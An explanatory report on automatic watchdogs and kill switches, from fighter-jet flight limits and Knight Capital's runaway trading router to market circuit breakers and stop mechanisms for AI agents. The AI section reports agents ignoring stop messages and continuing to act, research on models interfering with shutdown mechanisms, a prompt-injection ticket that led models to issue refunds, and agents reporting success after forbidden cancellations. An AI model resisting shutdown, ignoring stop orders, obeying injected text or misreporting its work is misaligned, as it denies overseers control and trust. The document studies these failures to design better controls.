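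Here *h* is the smallest safety margin along the predicted recovery path, and β sets how early the system intervenes. If β is 1, the backup has 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 3 and 90 per cent at 0.1. At zero margin it has full control. The backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees.

The team ran 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, with a human pilot trying to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to push the aircraft above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then below a floor of 18,700. In another, the pilot tried to break an airspace boundary, an altitude floor and a limit on g-forces several times in ten minutes. The aircraft never crossed the boundary or the altitude limits.

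The aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the team's model predicted. A designer who needed a strict limit of 4 g would have to set the system's limit slightly lower. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

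These tests show that a watchdog can restrain a pilot who is trying to defeat it, provided every command passes through it. The pilot attacked the limits only by moving the controls, and did not alter the software, the sensors or the map. The pilot could disengage Guardrails, and did so to end one test. An AI pilot with access to the off switch could do the same, even if the mathematics behind Guardrails were sound.

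AI has flown the X-62A in increasingly demanding tests. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, says earlier flights proved that an AI agent could pilot a fighter in a dogfight. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents using an infrared sensor intercepted airborne targets 27 times in eight flights. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) says that the aircraft followed AI commands within limits set by its users. In July 2026 DARPA announced that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, under human supervision.

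InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) notes that safety pilots stay aboard the X-62A. The Guardrails tests had a human at the controls, and the AI flights had humans ready to intervene, so neither shows how an automatic watchdog would perform as the only protection against an AI pilot.

### When a safe state is far away

Auto GCAS works because height above the ground is easy to measure, the designers know a manoeuvre that restores safety within seconds, and the pilot isn't trying to defeat the system. A hostile pilot could turn it off. If the pilot couldn't turn it off, they could still try to exploit the exceptions that make the system acceptable to cooperative pilots, for example by flying too slowly for a recovery or imitating a landing.

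A slower recovery would also make it harder for the system to time its intervention. If an aircraft took three seconds to roll level and could bend its path with only 1 g, it would need about 2,400 metres to recover from the same 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second. An alert pilot might have good reason to be diving at that height, so the watchdog could no longer treat the lack of a pull-up as a sign of trouble. It would have to interrupt many deliberate dives or wait until it was too late to recover.

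Some tasks, once started, have no safe state within reach. A program moving a hospital's records to a new database might delete the old ones as it goes, and stopping it halfway could leave doctors with two incomplete sets. A watchdog can't repair that, however early it detects the problem. The designer has to create the safe state beforehand by keeping the old database intact until somebody has checked the new one. The watchdog can then stop the program at any point, and the hospital can go back to the old records.

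## Trading halts and kill switches in financial markets

A trading program, unlike an aircraft, can stop at any moment, and it does no further damage by trading once it stops sending orders. But on 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital let a faulty program trade for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Knight had limits on the positions its traders could build up but had not connected those limits to anything that could stop the program.

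### Knight Capital's runaway router

The program was a router. It split each customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the fault to an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in the router (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). A counter had originally stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router, which left Power Peg with no way to stop, and did not retest it.

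In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Knight traded more than 397 million shares from 212 customer orders. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

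Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account, but their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and those servers started running Power Peg as well.

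The engineers were trying to understand the program before they stopped it. Two very simple limits would have made understanding it unnecessary. One compares the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered. The SEC gave this check as an example of what Knight lacked. It does the same job as Power Peg's lost counter, but because it sits outside the router, a programmer tidying up the router's code could not disable it by accident.

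The other is a limit on the size of the position. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have tripped in about a second, though some orders already on their way would still have gone through. The account also held positions from other sources, so a limit that low might have tripped unnecessarily on ordinary days, but even a $100 million limit would have tripped within a minute.

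A price limit would have done much less. Knight had one that kept orders within 9.5 per cent of the best price in the market. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had, and it could not have detected a program that sent far too many orders at reasonable prices.

### Checks at the last gate

Knight was already legally required to have such limits. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule requires a broker connected to an exchange to have controls that block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit, orders that exceed set limits on price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

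The position of a check matters as much as what it checks. Knight had controls in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for matching orders internally, but the router created the bad orders after they had passed all three. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control immediately before orders went to the market. The principle of complete mediation applies here too, because a check protects the market only from errors made upstream of it.

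Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, one of Knight's desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed only that system. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a limit.

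Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called it the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to have controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally.

Many exchanges also offer a kill switch that operates outside the broker. It cancels a firm's waiting orders and refuses new ones, either when the firm asks or when it crosses an agreed limit. The switch works even if the firm's software is malfunctioning and its staff are confused. But an exchange can count only the orders it receives. A firm trading on ten exchanges could stay below the limit at each one while its total position grew to almost ten times that limit, so the broker still needs to check the total.

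Neither kind of switch gets rid of shares the firm already holds. Stopping Knight's router put the program in a safe state, but the firm still had to unwind billions of dollars of positions at whatever prices it could get. A stop can even create a risky position if it comes after a firm buys shares but before it sells the matching futures meant to offset the risk. For trading, the best protection is a limit low enough that the firm can absorb the losses on whatever it holds when the switch trips.

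### Halting the whole market

Exchanges also have a watchdog for all traders at once, a market-wide circuit breaker that suspends trading in every share when a share-price index falls by a set amount. Traders know the exact limit but cannot disable the breaker.

American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent in one day in October 1987, and have struggled to set the right threshold ever since. The history appears in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and their regulatory body wrote with advice from large trading and investment firms. The first threshold was a fall of 250 points, which was then 12 per cent. By October 1997 it was 350 points, but the index had risen so much that this was only 4.5 per cent, a fall that had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. The index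 reached that threshold on 27 October 1997, triggering a halt. When trading resumed half an hour later, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and triggered a second halt, which closed the market for the day.

SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low, and in 1998 the exchanges raised them to falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. These proved too high to cause a halt in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes. The present thresholds are a compromise, set at falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent from the previous close of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Each of the first two stops trading for 15 minutes, at most once a day and only before 3.25 pm. The third closes the market until the next day.

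The 7 per cent halt tripped four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12.56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The watchdog worked well mechanically. A computer read the index once a second, and the exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 securities. On 16 March the halt began one second after the opening, before most of the index's shares had started trading. But options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts began. At the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures, staff halted trading manually after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which roughly 4,400 contracts traded.

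Such a halt stops trading, but it can't stop shares from losing value. The table also shows that on all four days the index later fell below the level at which the halt had begun.

It is harder to establish whether the pauses calmed the market, because nobody can observe how those days would have gone without them. The MWCB Working Group found that quoted prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, and judged that the halts had worked. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that shares became more volatile immediately after reopening, although the halts also encouraged traders to buy the shares that had fallen most. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning before the halts. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Chen thinks the market would probably have been fine without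 them.

### Four days in China

China's experience was much worse. After a steep fall in share prices in 2015, the authorities introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 per cent.

On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under China's new circuit breaker, the index fell 5 per cent and trading paused. Within seven minutes of reopening, the index was down 7 per cent, which triggered the second halt. In Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016), William Wong, a head of sales trading, said that investors "rushed to the door" because they feared the market would fall further. On 7 January the index triggered both halts again, and the market closed half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the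 circuit breaker that evening. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, the regulator said the mechanism had amplified the market's swings instead of calming them. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

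The sensor, rule and switch all worked as intended. The important difference from the American halts may be how close the second threshold was and what it triggered. After China's first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day, leaving investors unable to sell. In the United States, the second threshold is six percentage points below the first and triggers only another 15-minute pause. The American market in 1997 was closer to the Chinese case, with a second threshold that was just 200 index points below the first and closed the market for the day. Many in the industry later believed that this arrangement had added to the selling.

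### The magnet effect

Economists call the suspected problem the magnet effect, because the price seems drawn towards the threshold. It works like this:

1. The market falls close to the threshold, and traders know that a halt would leave them unable to sell.
2. Some who would otherwise have waited decide to sell now.
3. Their selling pushes the price closer to the threshold.
4. A halt is now more likely, which gives other traders the same reason to sell.

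*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) credits the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam with the argument that halts lead people to trade earlier than they ideally would and can therefore make prices less stable.

A small calculation shows how the feedback can cause a trip. Suppose that near the threshold, every point the index falls frightens traders into selling enough to lower it by another 0.3 of a point. That extra fall causes more selling, and so on, so a piece of bad news worth *s* points produces a total fall of

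*s*(1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + …) = *s*/0.7.

If the index is already down 6 per cent, news that would lower it by another 0.75 points without the feedback instead lowers it by 0.75/0.7, or about 1.07 points. The total fall is then about 7.07 per cent rather than 6.75 per cent, which crosses the 7 per cent threshold.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in a draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, asked whether this could happen among traders who respond sensibly to the rule. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how much a stock will eventually pay. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of it. If trading never stops, the price is a kind of average of the two valuations, weighted by each group's share of total wealth:

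*S* = 1/(*w*<sub>A</sub>/*S*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>/*S*<sub>B</sub>).

Here *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>B</sub> are the two groups' valuations, and *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> are their shares of wealth. If the optimists own 90 per cent of the wealth and value the stock at 100, and the pessimists value it at 98, the price is about 99.8.

When trading halts, investors can't adjust their holdings until the market reopens, and in the model the stock could lose almost any amount in the meantime. Anyone holding it with borrowed money might be ruined, so the optimists repay their loans and keep only the stock their own wealth can buy. The pessimists have to hold the rest, and they will do so only at their own valuation. The price at the moment of closure is therefore the lower of *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>B</sub>, which is 98, even though the pessimists own only a tenth of the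 wealth.

The optimists foresee this, so they reduce their borrowing before the halt. As the threshold approaches, the price moves towards the pessimists' valuation, and each piece of bad news has a larger effect. In one example, a quarter of the way through the day, the stock's daily volatility reaches 6 per cent at a 5 per cent threshold, compared with a peak of about 3.2 per cent without a circuit breaker. The effect is weaker later in the day, because a halt would lock investors in for less time.

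In one version of the model, halts make daily price swings of more than 6 per cent rarer but swings of between 4.5 and 6 per cent more common. The magnet effect does not arise under every set of assumptions. If safe bonds are plentiful and the optimists are rich enough to hold all the stock without borrowing, a halt can raise the price and reduce volatility.

The draft also warns that a designer who relies on past trading to set a threshold might make it too tight. Records from a time when no halt existed show how often the market fell by, say, 5 per cent, but they leave out the selling that a halt at that level would itself cause. The designer would therefore underestimate how often the halt would trip.

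### Evidence from real markets

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) report that market data support the model. According to Vereckey, they examined individual trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading became heavier, and price movements became more skewed towards sharp falls.

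The magnet effect would produce this pattern, but we would expect roughly the same in any market in serious trouble, because a fall of nearly 7 per cent usually follows alarming news. The pattern alone can't show how much of the turbulence came from the halt.

Several other studies find no magnet effect. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the international industry body for exchanges, examined the US trading halts of March 2020 and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before them.

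The MWCB Working Group points out that on 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07 per cent and then turned back before reaching the first threshold, at 7 per cent, and that it never reached the 13 per cent threshold on any of the four days with halts. The group concluded that neither threshold had acted as a magnet, but it lacked the data to draw a conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold. This evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of days, and where the index finally settled is a poor guide to how fast people were selling just before it had fallen 7 per cent.

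*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* studied 3,271 short trading interruptions on two major European venues and found that trading slowed as prices approached the threshold for an interruption. Falling prices began to recover. The results were the same whether or not the exchange disclosed the threshold, and whether high-frequency traders, whose programs react in fractions of a second, were more or less active. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* reports a similar cooling off as individual Chinese shares approach their daily price limits.

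These findings can be reconciled if the strength of the effect depends on how much a halt harms the investors caught in it. A brief interruption in one share does little harm to most of its holders, who can still trade everything else. When a further fall of two percentage points would close the entire market for the rest of the day, investors have much more to lose, particularly if they have borrowed. China's two bad days fit this explanation, but they were only two days, in a market that investors already had reasons to leave.

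### Limits on one trader and limits on everyone

The limit that would have stopped Knight differed from the limit that failed in China in what it measured. Both were fixed numbers that the agents could know, and in neither case did the agents need to tamper with anything.

A broker can enforce a position limit by checking each order just before it goes to the exchange. If the limit is $2 million, even a clever trader who knows about it can only choose which $2 million to risk, so the designer doesn't have to predict what the trader will do. A spending cap on an AI agent works the same way. The trader can still try to get around the limit by opening accounts with several brokers, or do harm that the limit doesn't measure, such as placing small orders to mislead others about demand.

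A market-wide halt depends on what all traders do together. Each trader knows that the others may sell and that trading will stop once enough of them have. Publishing the limit therefore gives traders a reason to sell before the halt, which changes the quantity the limit applies to. Similarly, if a fishery closed for the season once the whole fleet had caught 1,000 tonnes, every crew would have a reason to fish as fast as possible before the closure. If each of 100 boats had its own limit of 10 tonnes, the total limit would be the same, but no crew would gain by hurrying.

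Limits on individual traders can't fully replace a market-wide halt, because a crash can happen while every trader stays within them. Chen told Vereckey that the thresholds for a market-wide halt should be wider in markets that normally swing more, and that price alone is probably a poor trigger. Chen wants regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. A watchdog that did this would have to distinguish a panic from a reasonable response to terrible news, which takes far more understanding of the market than comparing an index with a number. Traders would also learn which signs it looked for, and might start selling when they saw them.

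## Stop functions, budgets and fixed rules in AI agent software

AI agents have a gateway much like the one between a trading program and the exchange. The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text, and an ordinary program around it turns some of that text into actions. The program runs a loop:

1. It sends the model the task and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, which names a tool, such as "send e-mail", and supplies the details.
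3. The program runs the tool.
4. It adds the tool's result to the record and goes back to the start.

Developers put stop functions at several points in this loop. A step limit ends the run after a set number of passes, such as 50. A time limit ends it at a deadline. A spending cap blocks further requests to the model once the budget is spent. An approval gate holds a tool call until a person allows or rejects it. A person or another program can also request cancellation at any moment.

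All of these can work out-of-band, because the model can do nothing more once the program stops running the loop.

These controls are weakest when the agent uses tools. A step limit counts a tool call as one step whether the tool reads a line from a file or runs a script that sends 10,000 e-mails. A more capable agent tends to do more in each step, so it can have a larger effect within the same 50-step limit. Ending the agent's loop also does not necessarily stop a tool that is already running.

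### Counting the money

A spending cap on each run does not limit the total. An agent capped at $50 per run can spend $2,000 if it or a scheduling program starts 40 runs. To hold the total to $50, the company has to count spending against the cap at the account that pays for all the runs.

Charges from many runs take time to reach a central account. If the watchdog checks the total only at intervals, the agents can overshoot the cap by up to

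overshoot = rate of spending × checking interval.

Forty runs that each cost 50 cents a minute cost $20 a minute together. Checking the total every minute limits the overshoot to about $20, while checking every hour allows $1,200. Requests still in progress add a little more. Switching to a faster model that spends twice as quickly doubles the overshoot, unless the company also checks twice as often.

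*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, drawn from public bug reports on 21 agent frameworks, the software packages that supply the loop. The same mistakes recur in projects that different people wrote, though the collection can't show how common overruns are, because Khan went looking for them. Many frameworks only send an alert after the money is spent, so a loop of failed retries at a few cents each can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices.

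The alternative is to reserve money before each request. The program estimates the most the request could cost and refuses it if that sum would take spending over the cap. Otherwise, it sets the sum aside, then returns whatever the request did not use. In 160 live test sessions, this method never exceeded the cap and never wrongly refused a request.

Reservations can fail to enforce a spending cap when an agent hands parts of its work to sub-agents that run at the same time. Suppose the cap is $10 and the total stands at $9. Two sub-agents read the total at the same instant, before each makes a request costing up to 80 cents. Each request fits under the cap on its own, so both go ahead, and the total can reach $10.60. If the counter handles one sub-agent at a time, the first reservation raises the total to $9.80 and the counter rejects the second.

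In Khan's tests, sub-agents sharing an unprotected counter exceeded the budget cap in all 30 trials, but in none when the counter was properly locked. Khan also wrote a library of about 1,180 lines that catches an unprotected counter before the program can run. The library guards against careless programming, but it protected the budget no better than a correct counter did. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked just as well.

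Reserving in advance causes a new kind of spurious trip. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times what requests turn out to cost. If it reserved 50 cents for each 10-cent request, 20 simultaneous requests would reserve the whole $10 cap while costing only $2, and the program would refuse the next one unnecessarily. A more exact estimate removes most of this excess but delays each request by roughly one to two seconds.

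The estimate also assumes a maximum length for the model's reply. Some models reason at length before they answer, and their providers charge for hidden reasoning that this maximum does not cover. A reservation can then be too small, so Khan treats reservations as a backup to the provider's own limits on reasoning.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that manages agents much as an operating system manages programs. The system charges each sub-agent's resource use to the agent that started it and to every agent above that one, so an agent can't enlarge its budget by starting helpers. If the system can't tell how much a call used, it charges the full amount reserved for it as a precaution. But if the accounting fails after an agent has acted on the outside world, the system can't undo the action.

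### Actions that land after the stop

Stopping the loop is simple when an agent does one thing at a time. But many frameworks run several tool calls at once to save time, and a pause or cancellation may not reach all of them. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether an agent's actions stop in six widely used frameworks when somebody pauses a run, rejects an action, cancels the run or lets it time out, and none of the frameworks passed every test.

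Each test ran a small workflow of plain functions, with no AI model. One function stood in for the tool and wrote a line to a log at the point where a real action would become irrevocable. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, such as a line written to the log while the run was waiting for approval. The results therefore concern only the frameworks and apply equally to weak and highly capable agents.

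| Framework | Another action lands during an approval pause | Action repeats when the run resumes | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands despite a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
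| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

The failure during a pause is the most serious. Suppose a support agent issues two calls together, one to refund a customer $400 and one to e-mail the customer that the money is on its way. The framework holds the refund for a manager's approval but sends the e-mail in the meantime. If the manager rejects the refund, the customer may already have read the e-mail.

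LangGraph can repeat actions because it reruns the interrupted step from the beginning after an approval. A step that charged a card before asking for approval therefore charges it a second time. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour. Three of the other frameworks avoid the problem by storing completed work.

In all five Python frameworks, cancelling a run did not stop a tool that was running on a separate thread, a common way to run slow tools. The caller saw that the run had ended, but the tool's action took effect afterwards.

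The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. OpenAI's framework rejects a time limit on any tool it cannot interrupt, so a developer learns of the problem while building the agent. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late tool had finished. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from outside, and the action took effect after the deadline.

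Khan then generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate and one to three actions, to check that the failure during a pause was not limited to hand-written tests. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the gate on its own path. A faster answer from the manager would not help, because LangGraph finishes the whole step before anyone can answer.

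A developer can avoid much of the danger by placing the approval step directly before the risky action, on the same path. But the developer has to know that "pause" applies to only one path, whereas LangGraph's documentation describes it as pausing the whole workflow.

The same fault affects software built for long-running business processes. Khan ran the tests on Temporal, which records each finished action so that a restart won't repeat it. Temporal did avoid repeats, but other actions still took effect during a pause, and tools that ran past their timeout still acted. Temporal delivers cancellation requests through heartbeats, so only tools that sent heartbeats stopped when cancelled.

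### How often real models trigger the fault

An action can take effect during a pause only if the model issues it alongside the call that needs approval. Khan measured how often this happens by running four models through LangGraph on three tasks chosen because they tend to make models issue calls together. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. DeepSeek's model accounted for none because it always made its calls one at a time.

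Every plan of this kind led to an action during the pause. This is expected from the results on random workflows, because the test workflow put the approval request on one path and the consequential action on another. The live runs mainly show how much the risk depends on a model's typical behavior.

The problem almost disappeared in ordinary work. Khan recorded the calls that GPT-4o and a Claude model made in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. In 71 cases a model issued a call that would have needed approval, and it never issued a harmless lookup at the same time. The models gathered information in parallel and then usually acted one step at a time.

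GPT-4o made two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 cases. When Khan gave it jobs that consisted of two separate actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, it issued both together in all 500 runs. Such jobs are fairly common in τ-bench, whose reference solutions require at least two changes in 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks.

The 13 public bug reports that Khan found offer some support. They describe repeated actions, cancelled runs that continued, or confusion when several approvals were pending. None describes an action taking effect while somebody was still deciding whether to approve it. People might not notice this failure, or might blame the tool, but so far the evidence for it comes from experiments.

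An attacker can also make the failure much more likely. In another test, a support ticket contained hidden instructions to issue a refund, an attack called prompt injection. GPT-4o issued the refund alongside other calls in 95 of 100 runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Across four models this happened in 121 of 400 runs, and each time the refund went through during the approval pause. A model's behavior in ordinary use is therefore not a reliable measure of the risk when an attacker can write text that the model will read.

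### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool does anything irreversible, it submits the action to the gate and waits. The gate applies these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released the same action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
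4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The gate needs only a label that stays the same if the framework repeats the action, not information about what the action does. "Refund for order 1182" is one such label. If a developer generated a new label for each attempt, the gate would treat each repeat as a new action and release it again.

An approval gate is a watchdog that holds back single actions and lets the agent continue. This kind of watchdog can enforce more rules than one that only halts the agent. For example, a lookup on another path can continue while a refund waits for approval. The design is fail-safe because the tool must not act if it cannot reach the gate. If someone forgets an approval request, the action waits forever unless the owner has added a timer that rejects it after a deadline.

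With the gate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. In a separate test on τ-bench, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and delayed each by about a millisecond.

The gate's simplicity made it easier to check, but its first version still had faults. Random tests revealed a sequence of requests that could release the same action twice. After Khan fixed this, a systematic search through the program's possible states showed that a late rejection could leave an action recorded as both released and rejected. With both faults corrected, Khan searched all 74.8 million states of a small version, which would be impossible for a language model, and found no violation.

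The guarantee holds only if every action that affects the outside world goes through the gate, a condition called complete mediation. Connecting a tool to the gate takes about 20 lines of code, but developers have to find every tool that needs connecting, and any they miss will bypass the gate. Khan wrote a program that searches for missed tools, but it can't inspect the code inside other people's software.

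The operating system can give firmer protection. One approach runs each tool in a compartment whose only network connection leads to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error when it tries to act, which the developer is likely to notice. A tool might still get around the network limits by writing to a shared file that another program acts on. In a test of three such routes, an unrestricted tool got out by all three, and further operating-system rules blocked them all. These restrictions work equally well whether a careless developer forgot the tool or a clever agent found it.

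An effective stop also doesn't help people decide when to use it. SoundGate ensures that a rejected payment does not go out, but the manager still has to recognise which payments to reject. If an agent submits 300 requests a day and each takes ten minutes of reading to judge properly, the manager would need 50 hours a day.

### Asking an agent to stop

Sending the agent a message telling it to stop would be simpler. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, compared this in-band stop with one that the surrounding program enforces. The message arrived in the output of one of the agent's own tools, as a line in a fixed format followed by a plain English request to issue no further commands.

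Six models each worked on a simulated task, with 20 trials per model for each kind of stop. When the agents could choose whether to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five models stopped in 8 of 100. The agents that carried on took 195 further actions.

In the other trials, the surrounding program searched every tool result for the fixed line and ended the loop as soon as it appeared. The agent stopped in all 120 trials and took no further actions. Munirathinam points out that the design guarantees this result, because the program ends the loop without giving the model another turn. The trials only confirm that the code worked with six real models.

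Those models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, all less capable than the current frontier models. Newer models might obey a stop message more or less often, which would change the figure of 28 but not the figure of 120.

In an earlier experiment that helps to explain the disobedience, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini received a stop message while checking the health of a server. The agents acknowledged the message in all 20 trials where it came in the conversation, and in none of the 20 where it came in the output of a command. They finished the job in all 40 trials, whether or not they had acknowledged the message, and ran about two and a half more commands on average.

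Agents were more willing to obey a request not to start than a request to stop midway. When a server displayed a notice at login that automated access was forbidden, four of the leading models in the study withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. This request is easier to obey because the agent has no half-finished work to abandon. However, a model's obedience at one point was a poor guide to its obedience at the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the four, was the model that stopped most reliably once it was running, but it withdrew at login in only 11 of 20 trials.

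The enforced stop never tripped in 60 trials without a stop message, but the tool output in those trials was harmless. An agent that opened a web page quoting the fixed line would presumably stop too, so anyone who could put text in front of the agent could halt it. An owner could prevent this by sending the order directly to the surrounding program, through a channel used only for that.

Agents can do more than ignore a stop message. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions not to. An enforced stop therefore has to be outside the agent's control and work regardless of its replies. If the surrounding program runs on a computer where the agent may edit any file, the agent can use its tools to change the code that is supposed to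 stop it. An owner can run that program on a separate machine and give the agent credentials that expire after a set time, so that anything that escapes the loop loses its access.

Munirathinam therefore limits the claim to loops that the operator controls. If an agent has started a separate process on another company's server, ending the loop does not stop that process. Somebody has to kill it there, revoke its credentials or cut its connection.

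### Rules that check each tool call

An enforced stop still needs a trigger. A limit on money spent or steps taken can provide one without examining the agent's actions. A watchdog with slightly more information can compare each action with a written rule and the facts in a database.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such rules on simulated airline customer service. The airline's policy forbids agents to cancel certain bookings, but the cancellation tool only checks that the booking exists. If the agent misapplies the policy, the tool cancels the booking without returning an error, and the agent may report success. With GPT-4o mini, 78 per cent of the observed failures were silent in this way.

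The researchers added four fixed rules between the model and the tools. Each rule is a short piece of ordinary code that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. When the agent tries to cancel a booking, for example, the rule looks up the fare, the time of purchase, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the journey. The rules can't change any data and don't use a language model.

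The rules raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repetition with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. Safety measures often reduce performance, but these rules improved it because failures usually resulted from a forbidden change, and blocking that change gave the agent a chance to recover.

The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent with the same rules. This result is less certain, because nobody has repeated it and the margin of error runs from almost no gain to about 21 percentage points. The rules blocked at least one call in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 trials, compared with 83 of 250 for GPT-4o mini. The more capable agent broke the policy less often, and catching it did not require more complex rules.

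In one task, a customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents handled this correctly in at most 1 of 16 trials without the rules and in all 16 with them. The customer can't mislead the rule, because it reads the database and doesn't see the customer's claims.

A fixed rule is not necessarily a good one. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's own solution also avoided the blocked call.

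| Rule | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Follow the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage rule was wrong 40 times out of 42, and because it was fixed code, it made the same mistake each time. The cancellation rule produced nearly all of the improvement and was the only rule whose removal made the agent less successful. An owner who installed all four rules and looked only at the overall gain would not have noticed that the baggage rule mostly blocked legitimate work.

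The rules also covered only what code can decide from stored data, so they could not apply a policy that calls for judgement, such as whether a customer's reason counts as a family emergency. If a rule itself crashed, the system let the call through, which avoids needless blocks but is the opposite of fail-safe. Blocking a call did not always lead to a good outcome either. On one task, the agent was repeatedly blocked by the same rule and failed all five trials.

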